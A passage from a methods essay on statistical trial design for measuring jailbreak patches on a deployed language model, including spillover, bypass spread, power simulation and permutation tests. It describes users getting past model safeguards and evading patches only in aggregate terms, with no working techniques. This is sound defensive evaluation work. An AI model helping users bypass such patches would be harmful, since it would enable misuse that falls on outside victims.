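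Jailbreak users keep learning, so a patch can affect their success rate even after it is removed. Suppose that half of the communities have the patch in the first month and the other half have it in the second, and that the patch lowers the share of users who succeed from 10% to 7%. With no lasting effects, both halves would show the true drop of 3 points. If the first half discovers a bypass that is more reliable than the original jailbreak, 13% of its users might succeed in the second month, after the patch is removed. That half would show a drop of 6 points, and the average of the two halves would be 4.5. If the patch had instead stopped the original jailbreak from spreading, only 8% of the first half might succeed in the second month. That half would show a drop of 1 point, and the average would be 2.

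The error can reverse the sign of the effect. *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments* simulates a treatment with a true effect of +20 that is repeatedly switched on and off. With the strongest lasting effects, the average estimate was about −18. The basic analysis then gave a significant result in the wrong direction in 11% of trials, and a more precise analysis did so in 38%. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) offers a correction for lasting effects of known duration, but no one knows how long users will retain a technique they have learned.

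### Leaving a known hole open

All of these designs leave some users without the patch for a time, even though the company knows that a jailbreak works on the unpatched model. In the running example, withholding the patch from 14 control communities of 1,000 members each would let about 420 more users jailbreak the model per month. The company should calculate this number before the trial and decide whether what it would learn justifies the additional jailbreaking.

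Medical researchers have argued about a similar problem for decades. *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* defends applying to cluster trials the usual standard that experts must honestly disagree about which treatment is better when the trial begins. A broad filter that blocks many honest requests can meet this standard because it may do more harm than good, but a narrow patch with almost no false alarms cannot.

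*Logistic, ethical, and political dimensions of stepped wedge trials* argues that if it is wrong to withhold an effective treatment, promising to provide it later does not make the delay right. It reports that 13 of 31 articles on staged trials published between 2010 and 2014 justified the design partly on the grounds that everyone gets the treatment in the end. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* accepts a staged trial when a gradual rollout is unavoidable. By that standard, a company must have reasons apart from the trial to release a patch gradually, such as testing for false alarms, and must not stretch out the rollout to gain statistical power.

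People in the control arm of a vaccine trial mostly bear the risk themselves and can refuse to take part. In a patch trial, when someone uses a jailbreak to write a scam or plan an attack, the victims are usually outsiders who never agreed to take part. This is a strong reason to set a lower limit on acceptable harm than a medical trial would.

For moderately harmful misuse, such as spam or crude insults, a delay of a few weeks seems defensible if experts really disagree about the filter. Control communities should keep all existing safeguards, and the company should still ban accounts for serious abuse in both arms. No delay is defensible for help with weapons capable of mass killing, or with attacks on hospitals and power grids. In the trial of a rare jailbreak with 105 communities of 1,000 users per arm, about 52 users would succeed in the control arm and 26 in the patched arm. If any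 of the 26 extra successes could lead to many deaths, the company should patch everyone, even though it will learn less about the effect.

The Ebola researchers faced the same pressure. *EBOVAC-Salone* describes plans for a vaccine trial in Sierra Leone that began as an individually randomised trial of 80,000 people. The planners redesigned it after a fierce debate about giving people a placebo during an outbreak, and as conditions changed. The new design would compare clusters vaccinated immediately with clusters vaccinated later, with about 800,000 participants in total. In Guinea, the team rejected a placebo and chose a delay of 21 days because symptoms appear within 21 days of infection in about 95% of cases. A company could likewise choose the shortest delay in which it can expect to see a difference.

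The company should also decide in advance what would end the trial early. If a jailbreak gives a user in the control arm help above a fixed level of danger, everyone should get the patch that day, without any statistical test. The trial could also end if total harm is too high, for example if the number of successful jailbreaks in the control arm reaches twice what was expected.

A third trigger for stopping is clear evidence of benefit. Repeated checks raise the risk of a false positive, so early checks need a stricter threshold than the usual 5%. The company could check the results once, halfway through, and stop if the p-value (the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the patch did nothing) is below 0.003. If the patch works as expected from the first day, the running trial would have a little under a 30% chance of stopping at that point.

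Stopping for benefit ends the comparison before most bypasses have had time to appear. If the misuse is mild and the main question is how long the patch will last, the company can reasonably leave out this trigger and keep the other two.

People outside the team that built the patch should apply the rules, since they have less to gain from a good result. In Guinea, an independent board ended the delayed arm even though the interim result had not reached the preset threshold of 0.0027. No vaccinated person in the immediate rings had fallen ill during the period counted in the analysis, and with the epidemic fading, the board saw little chance of enrolling many more rings. A company can also use judgement to depart from its fixed thresholds, but it should publish the reason.

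### Which design fits which situation

| Situation | Design | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Few jailbreaks cross between communities | Ordinary trial of whole communities | Hidden ties make the patch look weaker |
| Large communities with many well-insulated members | Buffer zones | Insulated users may respond differently |
| The company needs the direct effect on live users as well as the global effect | Two-stage, including communities with nobody and with everybody patched | Less power for the global effect; borrowed accounts |
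| Hundreds of communities, and doubt about whether spillover matters | Mixed experiment | Wide margins of error in the cluster part |
| A rare jailbreak that appears in one community at a time, and a filter that is ready to use | Ring design | Slow detection; too few outbreaks |
| The company would release the patch gradually anyway | Staged rollout with comparisons inside each month | Changes in popularity look like spillover |
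| Users forget techniques quickly, which is unlikely | Switching the patch on and off | Bypasses outlast the patch |
| Most jailbreaks come from public websites | None of these removes the spillover; rely more on direct tests | The trial misses much of the effect |
| The jailbreak gives seriously dangerous help | No trial; patch everyone at once | The size of the benefit stays uncertain |

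## Simulating power before the trial

The calculations so far mostly deal with one complication at a time. In a real trial, jailbreaks can cross between the arms and spread widely in some communities while users develop bypasses, and no simple formula covers all of this together. A company can instead write a program that simulates the whole trial, run it thousands of times and estimate power as the share of runs in which the planned test detects the patch's effect.

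*Simulation methods to estimate design power* (Arnold, Hogan and colleagues, 2011) sets out the basic procedure for simulating power in cluster-randomised trials. In a simple design with independent clusters, the simulated power agreed closely with the formula. A simulation of a patch trial must also model how jailbreaks spread. The simulation by Staples and colleagues is a good starting point, but it doesn't include public websites or bypasses.

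### What the program keeps track of

For each technique, every simulated user is in one of four states.

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Unaware | Has not come across the technique |
| Trying | Knows it but has not yet got a harmful answer with it |
| Sharing | Has got a harmful answer with it and may pass it on |
| Stopped | Knows it but never tried it, or gave up after failing |

The program also records whether each user has ever got a harmful answer with any technique, because that is the trial's outcome. The next table lists the values the company has to supply.

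| Parameter | Meaning | Where a value could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | Who can pass a technique to whom | Shared memberships, reposts and matching prompts |
| Starting users | Share of users who know the technique on the first day | The first days of past jailbreaks in the logs |
| Interest | Chance that a user who learns a technique tries it, which differs between communities | Each community's past success rate |
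| Passing chance | Daily chance that a sharing user teaches a given contact | How fast past jailbreaks grew |
| Posting chance | Daily chance that a sharing user puts the technique on a public site | Dates when past jailbreaks reached public sites |
| Finding chance | Daily chance that an unaware user finds a posted technique | First uses of texts that none of the user's contacts had sent |
| Success chance | Chance that a day's attempt works, with and without the patch | Running the jailbreak many times against both versions of the model |
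| Sharing factor | How readily patched users share after a success, compared with unpatched users | Logs from earlier patches |
| Giving-up chance | Chance that a user stops after a failed attempt | What blocked users did after earlier patches |
| Bypass chance | Chance that a blocked user finds a bypass | How soon reworked versions appeared after earlier patches |
| Missed answers | Share of harmful answers that the grader misses | Human checks of a random sample |

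### The algorithm

1. Build the network from the ties the company has found. Add further ties between communities until the outside share matches the company's estimate.
2. Assign half of the communities to the patch, using the procedure planned for the real trial, including any matching.
3. Pick the starting users at random and put them in the sharing state.
4. For each unaware user, work out the chance of learning the technique today. Multiply together the chances that each sharing contact and the public site fail to reach the user, and subtract the result from 1. Users who learn the technique start trying it or stop, depending on their community's interest.
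5. Let each trying user make an attempt, with the success chance for their arm. Those who succeed start sharing, and the sharing factor lowers the passing chance of those who have the patch. Those who fail either try again the next day or stop.
6. Let sharing users post the technique on the public site, where anyone can find it from the next day.
7. Give each patched user who failed a chance to find a bypass. Treat the bypass as a new technique with its own success chance, and let it spread in both arms through steps 4 to 6.
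8. Repeat steps 4 to 7 for every day of the trial.
9. Record what the real trial would record. For the running example, draw 300 users per community from a list fixed on the first day, delete at random the harmful answers that the grader would miss, and count the users who still have at least one.
10. Run the planned statistical test and save the p-value and the estimated effect.
11. Repeat steps 1 to 10 many times. The share of runs with a p-value below 0.05 is the power.
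12. Repeat everything with a patch that changes nothing. The share of runs with a p-value below 0.05 is now the false positive rate.

The program can also calculate the global effect by patching everyone in some runs and no one in others. Comparing this effect with the average estimate from step 10 shows how far off the trial's result would be on average.

### Six users over two days

Suppose six users are connected in a line, A–B–C–D–E–F, each tied only to the users next to them. A, B and C form an unpatched community and D, E and F a patched one, so one of the five ties, C–D, crosses between the arms. C has already succeeded with the technique, which is also on a public site.

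The passing chance is 0.5 and the finding chance is 0.1. An attempt has a 0.9 chance of success without the patch and a 0.4 chance with it. Patched users share half as readily after a success, so their passing chance is 0.25. A blocked user has a 0.2 chance of finding a bypass, which has a 0.8 chance of working. Everyone who learns a technique tries it once. These values are invented, and they are high so that something happens within two days.

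For each event, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the event happens if that number is below the event's probability. The table gives each probability, with the number drawn in brackets.

| User | Day 1, learning | Day 1, attempt | Day 2, learning | Day 2, attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 (0.64), no | – | 0.55 (0.40), yes | 0.90 (0.35), succeeds |
| B | 0.55 (0.31), yes | 0.90 (0.52), succeeds | – | – |
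| C | Already knows | Already succeeded | – | – |
| D | 0.55 (0.12), yes | 0.40 (0.71), fails | – | 0.80 (0.44), succeeds with a bypass |
| E | 0.10 (0.83), no | – | 0.325 (0.58), no | – |
| F | 0.10 (0.07), yes | 0.40 (0.22), succeeds | – | – |

On day 1, B and D can learn the technique from C or from the site, so each has a 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 chance of learning it. The others can learn it only from the site. F finds it there, and D learns it from C, who is in the other arm. The patch blocks D, who then draws 0.15 in the search for a bypass and finds one. On day 2, E can learn the technique from the site or from F, who has the patch and shares less, so E's chance is 1 − 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.325.

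All three unpatched users have succeeded, compared with two of the three patched users, a difference of one-third. With the same random numbers, all six would have succeeded if nobody had the patch, and only C, D and F if everybody had it. Working this out takes two extra draws, 0.66 for an attempt by E, which succeeds, and 0.60 for a search by B for a bypass, which fails. The global effect in this run is therefore one-half, so the trial's estimate is too low. One run with six users is too little to draw a conclusion from, so the program has to average over many runs.

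### Checking the program and choosing the number of runs

A small coding error can change every result, so the company should first test the program on cases with known answers. If the company switches off all spreading and gives communities fixed success rates of about 10% and 7%, with a k of 0.25, the simulation should give power close to the formula's 81% for 14 communities per arm.

Arnold and colleagues also recommend running the program with no treatment effect, as in step 12. Over 10,000 repetitions, a correct test should give a false positive rate between about 4.6% and 5.4%. A rate of 7% would point to a bug, or to a test that is too lenient with so few communities. In one of their analyses, Staples and colleagues avoided the second problem by simulating 20,000 trials without an effect and setting the significance threshold at the level that 5% of them passed.

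Simulated power has a chance error of its own, because it comes from a limited number of runs. If the true power is p, its standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/runs)

With p = 0.8 and 1,000 runs, this is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000) = 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points.

| Runs | Standard error | Range that contains 95% of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | 72% to 88% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 77.5% to 82.5% |
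| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 79.2% to 80.8% |

Arnold and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 runs, which is enough to tell a good design from a bad one. *Mind the gap*, a simulation study of ways to balance the arms of small cluster trials, used 20,000 runs for each scenario, which gave a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. Many researchers do not report this error. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017) counted 93 simulation studies that did not mention it in one volume of a statistics journal.

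The same guide recommends saving the state of the random number generator before each run. If run 4,120 crashes, the programmer can then recreate it without repeating the first 4,119. The guide also recommends comparing analysis methods on the same simulated data, so that chance affects them equally.

Computing time should not be a serious obstacle. With 28 communities of 1,000 users and a 30-day trial, the program updates 840,000 user-days per run, or 840 million over 1,000 runs.

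### Fitting the program to past jailbreaks

The company can set most of the program's parameters by fitting them to past jailbreaks. It starts with rough estimates. For example, if a jailbreak grew by 30% a day and each user sharing it had about 15 unaware contacts who would all succeed with it, the chance of a user passing it to a given contact was about 2% a day. The company then runs the program without the patch and adjusts the values until the simulated jailbreaks resemble the real ones in how many users they reached by a given day, in what share of communities they took off, and when they appeared on public sites. It should leave a few past jailbreaks out of the fitting and check that the program reproduces those too.

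The company needs records of where users' first jailbreaks came from as well as a growth curve, because different mechanisms can produce the same curve. A jailbreak might spread mostly between friends in the same community or mostly through a website, and the trial would have far more power in the first case. If several sets of parameter values fit the data equally well, the company should keep them all and calculate power for each.

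Published data can only roughly guide simulations of public sites. A constant posting chance of about 4% a day would produce the average delay of 23 days that Shen and colleagues found. But it would give a given family a less than 1% chance of waiting as long as the slow Discord family's 109 days, so the simulation needs a lower posting chance for secretive communities than for open ones. The JailbreakChat votes that Piet and colleagues used could show how interest in a posted jailbreak rises and falls, but not how many people copied it, since only logged-in users could vote. The site has been closed since 2024.

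Unlike the sample-size formula, the simulation produces some of the variation between communities itself, because jailbreaks take off in some communities and not others. If the company also gave its communities levels of interest that varied as much as their past success rates, it would count this variation twice. It should instead adjust the interest levels until the simulated success rates vary as much as the real ones did.

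Malaria researchers recently built a similar program. In *Combining statistical and dynamical modelling*, Challenger, Biggs and colleagues (2026) fit a model of malaria transmission to each cluster's pre-trial infection rate, corrected for sampling error, and then simulate the trial and its surveys. In their main example, a two-year trial of a new type of mosquito net with 20 clusters per arm, the standard formula gave 80% power, but the simulated trial had high power only from month 4 to month 22. Before that the effect was still small, and near the end it faded as the insecticide on the nets wore off. As infections fell, k rose, especially in the arm with the new nets.

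In another example, young children in half of the clusters also received preventive drugs. Power fell sharply if the trial measured those children, even though each arm had the same number of clusters with the drugs. A patch trial could lose power in the same way if moderators delete jailbreaks on only some servers. Challenger and colleagues have not yet tested their program against past trials, so it is unclear how accurate its power estimates are.

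A program can also become too detailed. Halloran and colleagues advise planners to add a complication only if it is likely to affect the choice of design. In a patch trial, the public site and bypasses clearly meet that criterion, but the time of day when users are online probably doesn't.

### A worked case from the COVID-19 pandemic

Sheen, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *The required size of cluster randomized trials of nonpharmaceutical interventions*, estimated how large a trial of measures such as mask mandates would have to be. Their best-known estimate is 220 communities in total, about 110 per arm, with 100 people tested in each community. Such a trial would have 80% power to detect a measure that cuts transmission by 40%. It would last only 11 days, the length they set for one generation of infection, which is the time between one person catching the virus and the next person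 catching it from them.

They first simulated outbreaks in separate communities, where people had 15 contacts on average. In the larger communities, the measure started when about 0.5% of people were infectious. From that point they continued each outbreak twice, once with the measure and once without, and stored the results of 3,000 simulations. To imitate a trial, they drew communities for each arm from the stored results, tested a sample of people before and after the 11 days, and compared how fast infections had grown. They ran 10,000 simulated trials for each number of communities they tried, to find the number that gave 80% power.

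They also derived approximate formulas, and the figure of 220 is less reliable for large communities than for small ones. For communities of 100 people where everyone takes a test, the simulation showed that 111 communities per arm were needed, which agrees with the formula. For communities of 10,000 with 100 people tested, the figure of 110 per arm comes from the formula, which can be too low. It gives about 155 per arm for communities of 1,000 with 100 tested, but the simulation showed that 345 were needed.

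Most of this gap probably arises because the formula ignores chance error in the first round of tests. When 0.5% of people are infectious, a random sample of 100 contains no infectious person about 60% of the time, so it gives little information about how fast the infection is growing. Sheen and colleagues warn that the formula is likely to give too low a number when the trial tests only a small share of each community.

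The trial needs so many communities partly because cases are scarce, which is one of the main reasons. Testing all 10,000 people would reduce the number needed from about 110 communities per arm to six, according to the formula. Superspreading, where a few people cause most of the infections, increases the number. With extreme superspreading, the trial in communities of 100 needs about 720 communities in total, and about 3,500 if the measure also cuts transmission by only 20%. Waiting for a second generation of infections reduces the number by about two-thirds on average, because the effect has time to build up.

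A company testing a patch has two advantages. Its logs cover every user, so it can look for harmful answers across a whole community, and a month is long enough for many rounds of sharing. It will probably still need more than six communities per arm. Sheen and colleagues gave all communities the same underlying conditions and allowed no infections to cross between them. The second assumption let them simulate each community once and reuse it in many trials. Simulations of a patch trial can't reuse communities this way, because what happens in one community depends on which of the others have the patch.

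### Reporting a range instead of one number

A single power figure does not show the assumptions behind it. The next table gives the power of the running example with 22 communities per arm, the number that allows for a k of 0.35. The values come from the sample-size formula and the dilution rule, so they leave out take-off and bypasses. A company could lay out its simulation results in the same way. The first two values of γ are the example company's low and middle estimates from direct ties, and the last two include public websites.

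| γ | k = 0.25, half of the effect direct | k = 0.25, no direct effect | k = 0.35, half of the effect direct | k = 0.35, no direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 92% | 88% | 75% | 69% |
| 0.13 | 88% | 77% | 70% | 56% |
| 0.20 | 83% | 59% | 63% | 40% |
| 0.33 | 68% | 24% | 48% | 16% |

Depending on which assumptions in the table they chose, a planner who wanted approval for the trial could truthfully report 88% power and a sceptic could truthfully report 16%. The table also shows that the direct share of the effect is the uncertainty worth reducing first. If γ is 0.33 and k is 0.25, learning that half of the effect is direct raises the expected power from 24% to 68%, and the company can get a rough estimate of that share from its cheaper tests.

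The company should decide which combinations have to reach 80% power before it sees the results. Requiring 80% for every combination would usually rule out the trial, but the simulation is pointless if only the best case has to reach it. A reasonable rule is to require 80% at the middle values and at least 50% at the pessimistic ones. Under that rule, 22 communities per arm are too few unless the company has good reason to think that γ and k are both low.

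Another option is to report the smallest effect the trial could detect with 80% power under each set of assumptions. Biggs and colleagues did this for a malaria trial with 20 clusters per arm, 50 people measured per cluster and an infection rate of 10% in the control arm. If k were 1.2, the trial could reliably detect only a treatment that cut the rate to 2%. Managers may find this easier to judge than a power percentage, because they can ask whether any patch is likely to work that well.

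Even a careful calculation can leave a wide range of possible sample sizes. Sheen and colleagues tried their method on a trial of mask promotion in Bangladesh that had 300 villages per arm, and concluded that a similar trial would need between 200 and 400.

### What more runs cannot fix

Extra runs reduce the simulation's chance error, but not the error from ties missing from the network. If the example company built its network only from the ties it saw, γ would be 0.07 instead of 0.13. In the second column of the table, it would report 88% power instead of the true 77%, and 10,000 runs would make the wrong answer look precise. The company can add invisible ties to the simulation to see how much they would matter, but it needs outside evidence to know how many there are.

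A bypass posted on a popular site would affect all 28 communities at once, so the company should report power separately for trials with and without such a post. Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone posts a working bypass in the first week, and that this would cut power from 80% to 10%. Average power over many runs would be 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 10% = 59%, but any one trial would have either 80% or 10% power, depending on whether the post appears. The company should also say that the 30% is a guess, since a few past patches can't establish how often such posts appear.

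Attackers' responses to the patch are the hardest part to simulate. The program gives each blocked user a fixed chance of finding a bypass, based on earlier patches. Real users may try harder if the patch blocks something they value, or work together once they notice that some accounts still have the old filter. If they learn that a trial is under way, some may hold back a bypass until it ends, which would make the patch look better than it is. A programmer can write rules for any of these reactions, but has no data on how likely they are.

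For these reasons, simulation is more reliable for comparing designs than for predicting the power of any one of them. Halloran and colleagues point out that a model can help researchers choose a design even if it doesn't describe every part of the transmission process correctly. If merging linked servers gives more power under every plausible set of assumptions, the company can merge them even if it doubts every individual power estimate. If the ranking of designs changes with the assumed bypass chance, the company should look at how users reacted to its earlier patches before choosing one.

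## Analysing the trial and interpreting a null result

The company should choose its analysis before the first community gets the patch. If it chooses after seeing the results, it can probably find a method that makes the patch look good, because there are many ways to compare the communities' success rates. It should write down in advance the main outcome, the last day of measurement, the statistical test, any adjustment for past behaviour and the values of γ, the crossing share, that it finds plausible.

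The test should treat each community as one observation, because the company assigned communities and not users. If the trial has several main outcomes, the test must also allow for the higher risk of a false positive. If three unrelated outcomes each have a 5% risk of a false positive, the risk of at least one is 14%.

### Testing by reshuffling the assignments

A permutation test needs no formula for the standard error. If the patch does nothing, each community would have had the same success rate in either arm, so the company can calculate the difference under any other random assignment by relabelling the communities. The p-value is the share of all possible assignments that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

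Here is a tiny trial with four matched pairs.

| Pair | Control | Patched | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 8% | 4 |
| 2 | 11% | 8% | 3 |
| 3 | 9% | 7% | 2 |
| 4 | 8% | 7% | 1 |

The average difference is 2.5 points. Swapping the labels within a pair reverses the sign of its difference, as *Permutation tests for experimental data* explains, so four pairs have 2⁴ = 16 possible results. Only the real assignment and the one with every label swapped give an average of at least 2.5 points in either direction. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2/16 = 0.125, the smallest possible with four pairs, even if the patch stops every jailbreak.

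In a two-sided randomisation test, the smallest possible p-value is 0.063 with five matched pairs and 0.031 with six, so five pairs cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold. *School-Based Sexual and Reproductive Health Services for Prevention of Adolescent Pregnancy*, which describes a trial in Ugandan schools, accordingly gives six matched pairs as the minimum. With 14 unmatched communities per arm there are about 40 million possible assignments, so the company can use a random sample of 10,000 rather than all of them.

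The reshuffling has to follow the procedure that produced the real assignment. In some trials, researchers discard every assignment that leaves the arms too different and draw one from the rest, a method called covariate-constrained randomisation, which *Performance of model-based vs. permutation tests* describes. A company could also discard assignments with too many ties between the arms. It must then reshuffle only among the assignments it kept, and it must keep enough of them, because with 30, including mirror images, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/30, or 0.067.

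In the simulations in *Analysis methods for covariate-constrained cluster randomized trials with time-to-event outcomes*, the reshuffling test's false positive rate stayed close to the intended level, but was too low when the analysis ignored the characteristics used to balance the arms. Adjusting for more characteristics that did not predict the outcome made false positives more common with other tests, but not with the reshuffling test.

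### False positives when communities are connected

If the patch affects nobody, the reshuffling test keeps its false positive rate however closely the communities are connected. Jailbreaks that cross between the arms would have crossed in the same way under any other assignment. *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Randomization Tests of Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2019) confirms that the test is valid for the hypothesis that the treatment has no effect on anyone. The test is not valid for narrower hypotheses, such as that the patch has no spillover.

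"No effect on anyone" is also a stronger claim than "no benefit from a launch". In the earlier example of a bypass that reached the control arm, the patch's average global effect was zero, yet the arms differed by 1.5 points. A significant result would correctly reject "no effect on anyone", because the patch changed what happened to users, but the company would be wrong to conclude that a launch would help.

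An ordinary t-test has no such guarantee, because it estimates the standard error as if the communities were independent. *Network experimentation at scale* acknowledges that Facebook's standard errors and confidence intervals rest on the same assumption. The assumption is less of a problem when the patch is useless. Barrios, Diamond and colleagues (2012), in *Clustering, Spatial Correlations and Randomization Inference*, proved that researchers can ignore correlations between clusters if they have many clusters of equal size, assign them at random and study a treatment with the same effect on everyone. A useless patch meets the last condition because it has no effect on anyone.

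They also simulated earnings in 49 US states (counting Washington, DC), with correlations across state borders. When they treated nine states chosen at random, tests with an intended false positive rate of 5% had actual rates of 5.0% to 7.6%. When they instead treated the states that really had higher minimum wages, many of which are neighbours, tests that ignored the cross-border correlations performed badly. A company that hand-picks a group of linked servers to patch would have the same problem.

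Small trials also carry a risk of bias. *Permutation‐based multiple testing corrections for P‐values and confidence intervals* cites earlier work suggesting that standard methods have little small-sample bias with 14 or more clusters per arm, but some bias with seven. The running trial is right at that boundary, which is a good reason to use the reshuffling test.

When the patch does have an effect, interference can make the usual standard error too small. If two communities both get jailbreaks from a third, their outcomes will tend to rise or fall together, depending on whether the third has the patch. *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference* (2017) suggests multiplying the estimated variance by the average number of communities that share an influence with a given community, including itself. If that number is four, the standard error doubles. The average is enough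 only if outcomes are about equally noisy in all communities, and using the largest number for any community is safer. If all 28 influence one another through a public website, the standard error becomes more than five times as large and the trial is useless. This correction assumes the worst case and was derived for assignment by coin toss, and interference can also make an estimate more precise.

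Staples and colleagues write that mixing between clusters lowers power and makes a false discovery more likely, which seems to contradict the first of these claims. Mixing does raise the share of significant results that are wrong, but it doesn't raise the share of useless patches that give a significant result. Suppose a company tests 200 patches, of which 100 work as well as the one in the running example and 100 do nothing.

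| γ | Power | Working patches with a significant result | Useless patches with a significant result | Share of significant results that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 81 | 5 | 6% |
| 0.25 | 30% | 30 | 5 | 14% |
| 0.45 | 6% | 6 | 5 | 45% |

The false positive rate is 5% in every row, so the last column rises only because fewer working patches pass. The simulations by Staples and colleagues do not contradict this, because both of their analyses kept the false positive rate at 5%, one by reshuffling the labels within pairs.

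A significant result from an underpowered trial also tends to exaggerate the diluted effect. When γ is 0.25, the measured difference averages 1.5 points, but only differences of about 2 points or more are significant. Every significant estimate in the patch's favour therefore overstates that effect by at least a third.

### Adjusting for past behaviour

The company can recover some power by adjusting for pre-trial differences between the arms. Suppose the success rate last month, before anyone had the patch, was 1 point lower in the communities that later received it than in the control communities. If past differences typically persist at 60% of their size, the company subtracts 0.6 points from the measured difference. Over many possible assignments, the adjustment barely changes the average estimate, but it removes part of the noise.

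In Facebook's tests on commuting areas, this kind of adjustment sometimes cut standard errors by over 30%, about as much as doubling the number of clusters would. In the running example, one past month of data on 300 users per community would cut the standard error by about a quarter, assuming communities keep their relative rates. With γ at 0.25 and no direct effect, power would rise from 30% to about 47%. If the company graded enough past users to remove nearly all chance error from the past rates, the cut would be about 40% and power would reach about 66%. Past rates would be much less useful if jailbreaks spread unpredictably.

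Facebook also gains precision by analysing only the users who encountered the change. The equivalent here would be to count only people who tried a jailbreak, which is a mistake if the patch affects how many people try. For example, 150 of every 1,000 control users might try a jailbreak and 100 succeed, while in the patched arm the jailbreak circulates less, so 90 try and 60 succeed. Two-thirds of those who try succeed in each arm, so the patch would appear useless even though it prevented 40% of successes. Facebook's engineers check for this problem by comparing the number of users who encounter the change in each arm. The Stories experiment passed that check, but most of the outcomes for people who posted stories failed a further check on users who had not encountered the change.

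### Using the map of ties

A user whose friends already know a jailbreak is more likely to learn it, with or without the patch. Adjusting for whether a user's friends know it removes variation that the community's average rate cannot explain. *Leveraging Contact Network Information in Clustered Randomized Trials of Infectious Processes* (Staples, Prague and colleagues, 2016) simulated infections in 48 separate clusters of about 200 people. At the start, 2% of people were infected in half of the scenarios and 25% in the other half. A strong treatment then cut the chance of infection per contact from 30% to 10% for five rounds of contact.

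| Adjustment | Average power | How often 95% intervals contained the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 98% |
| Number of infected contacts at the start | 91% | 97% |
| All 12 network and infection measures | 94% | 92% |

Counting each person's infected contacts produced almost all of the gain. Adding the other measures raised power slightly but made the intervals too narrow. The count reduced the typical error by 27 percentage points more when 25% of people were infected at the start than when 2% were, so it would help less with a jailbreak that few people know yet. The count also helped less in networks with hubs.

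The gain would probably be smaller in a patch trial because, despite the paper's title, the simulated studies did not assign treatment at random. A cluster's chance of treatment depended on its number of infected contacts, and correcting for this added noise to the unadjusted estimate. The clusters also had no ties between them, so the study does not show that adjustment can make up for dilution.

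The same paper analysed how a loan programme spread in 49 Indian villages, with less impressive results. In a comparison of villages with many and few local leaders, adjusting for network measures alone barely changed the standard error (0.060 against 0.058). It fell to 0.031 only when the researchers also adjusted for age and sex. In a comparison based on membership of a self-help programme, neither adjustment reduced the standard error.

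A company can also use the network to count what happens after a jailbreak succeeds. In *Using HIV Transmission Networks to Investigate Community Effects in HIV Prevention Trials*, Wertheim, Kosakovsky Pond and colleagues (2011) built a network of 502 men with HIV in San Diego, with 345 links between men whose viruses were genetically similar. They simulated trials that assigned individuals to arms, with 5,000 people and about 100 expected infections per arm if the treatment did not work. They placed the infected participants at random on the network and removed some links from those who were treated to represent reduced transmission. The standard analysis counted the infected people in each arm. The alternative gave each infected person a score of one plus their number of links, and tested the difference between arms with a permutation test.

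At every level of protection tested, the network score could give more power than the simple count, but only if the treatment removed a larger share of links than of infections. The gain was greatest for treatments that prevented few infections, because the simple count already had at least 80% power once a treatment prevented 35% of infections. The network score kept the intended false positive rate when the treatment did nothing. It lost power when the network included fewer infected people from outside the trial.

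For a patch, each successful user's score could be one plus the number of their contacts who later send a near-identical jailbreak. If 100 control users succeed and have 50 such contacts in total, and 90 patched users succeed and have 27, the total scores are 150 and 117. The score falls by 22%, while the number of successful users falls by 10%. In a trial of whole communities, the company would have to reshuffle communities, and the gain in power could differ from that in San Diego. The score also combines successes with spread, so it is better as a secondary outcome than as the estimate of a launch's effect.

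If the company drew its map before the trial, the map does not depend on the assignment, so errors in it make these adjustments less useful but do not create false positives in a reshuffling test. Estimates of spillover are more sensitive to such errors. *Sensitivity analysis for contamination in egocentric-network randomized trials with interference* reanalysed a trial that trained people who inject drugs to teach their contacts safer habits. Earlier analyses had assumed that the groups of contacts were separate. Allowing for missing ties between groups suggested that those analyses may have understated the benefit to contacts and overstated the benefit to the people trained.

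A map drawn during the trial is even riskier, because blocked users may join unpatched servers to look for help, which creates new ties between the arms. If the company adjusts for those ties, its estimate may leave out a real effect of the patch. The company should use the old map for the main analysis and study the new ties separately.

### Testing for spillover

The company can test whether patching some communities affects jailbreak success in others by holding some assignments fixed and reshuffling the rest. *Conditional randomization tests of causal effects with interference between units* (2017) develops tests of this kind. The company might choose ten focal communities before the trial and later check whether those with more patched neighbours had lower jailbreak success rates, making the comparison separately among patched and control focal communities. It then reshuffles the other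 18 assignments many times and repeats the calculation. Without spillover, the focal communities' success rates would be the same in every reshuffle, so a real pattern that is unusually strong compared with the reshuffled ones is evidence of spillover.

Comparing control users near patched communities with control users far from them is less reliable. *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference* (2024) notes that distance from treated people is not random even when treatment is. A well-connected user is close to some patched community under almost any assignment, and well-connected users may also succeed at jailbreaking more often. The paper instead tests whether a person's outcome would change across assignments that keep them beyond a chosen distance from anyone treated. One example measures distance by messages exchanged and tests for effects on people who exchanged fewer than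 ten with anyone treated.

Tests for spillover have little power with 28 communities. Suppose half of an average user's ties lead outside the community and the patch works only through contacts. Control communities with 30% of their outside ties in the patched arm would have a jailbreak success rate of 9.55%, compared with 8.95% for those with 70%. Detecting that gap would take about 360 communities in each group, so the company should not treat a non-significant result as evidence that there is no spillover.

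A mixed experiment also tests for spillover, and *Testing for arbitrary interference on experimentation platforms* (2017) describes a version that limits false positives without requiring a map of who is connected to whom. Comparisons between separate trials are harder to interpret. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* cites 14 trials of hip protectors. The trials that assigned groups found large benefits, while those that assigned individuals had mixed results. But in 34 trials of care for depression, the two designs found very similar effects.

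### From the measured difference to the global effect

Suppose the success rate is 9.25% in the control arm and 7.75% in the patched arm. The difference is 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 3.5. If the patch works only through contacts, dividing the difference and both ends of the interval by 1 − 2γ gives an estimate of the global effect and its confidence interval.

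| γ | Divide by | Global effect (points) | 95% interval | Implied success rate with nobody patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.9 | −0.6 to 4.4 | 9.4% |
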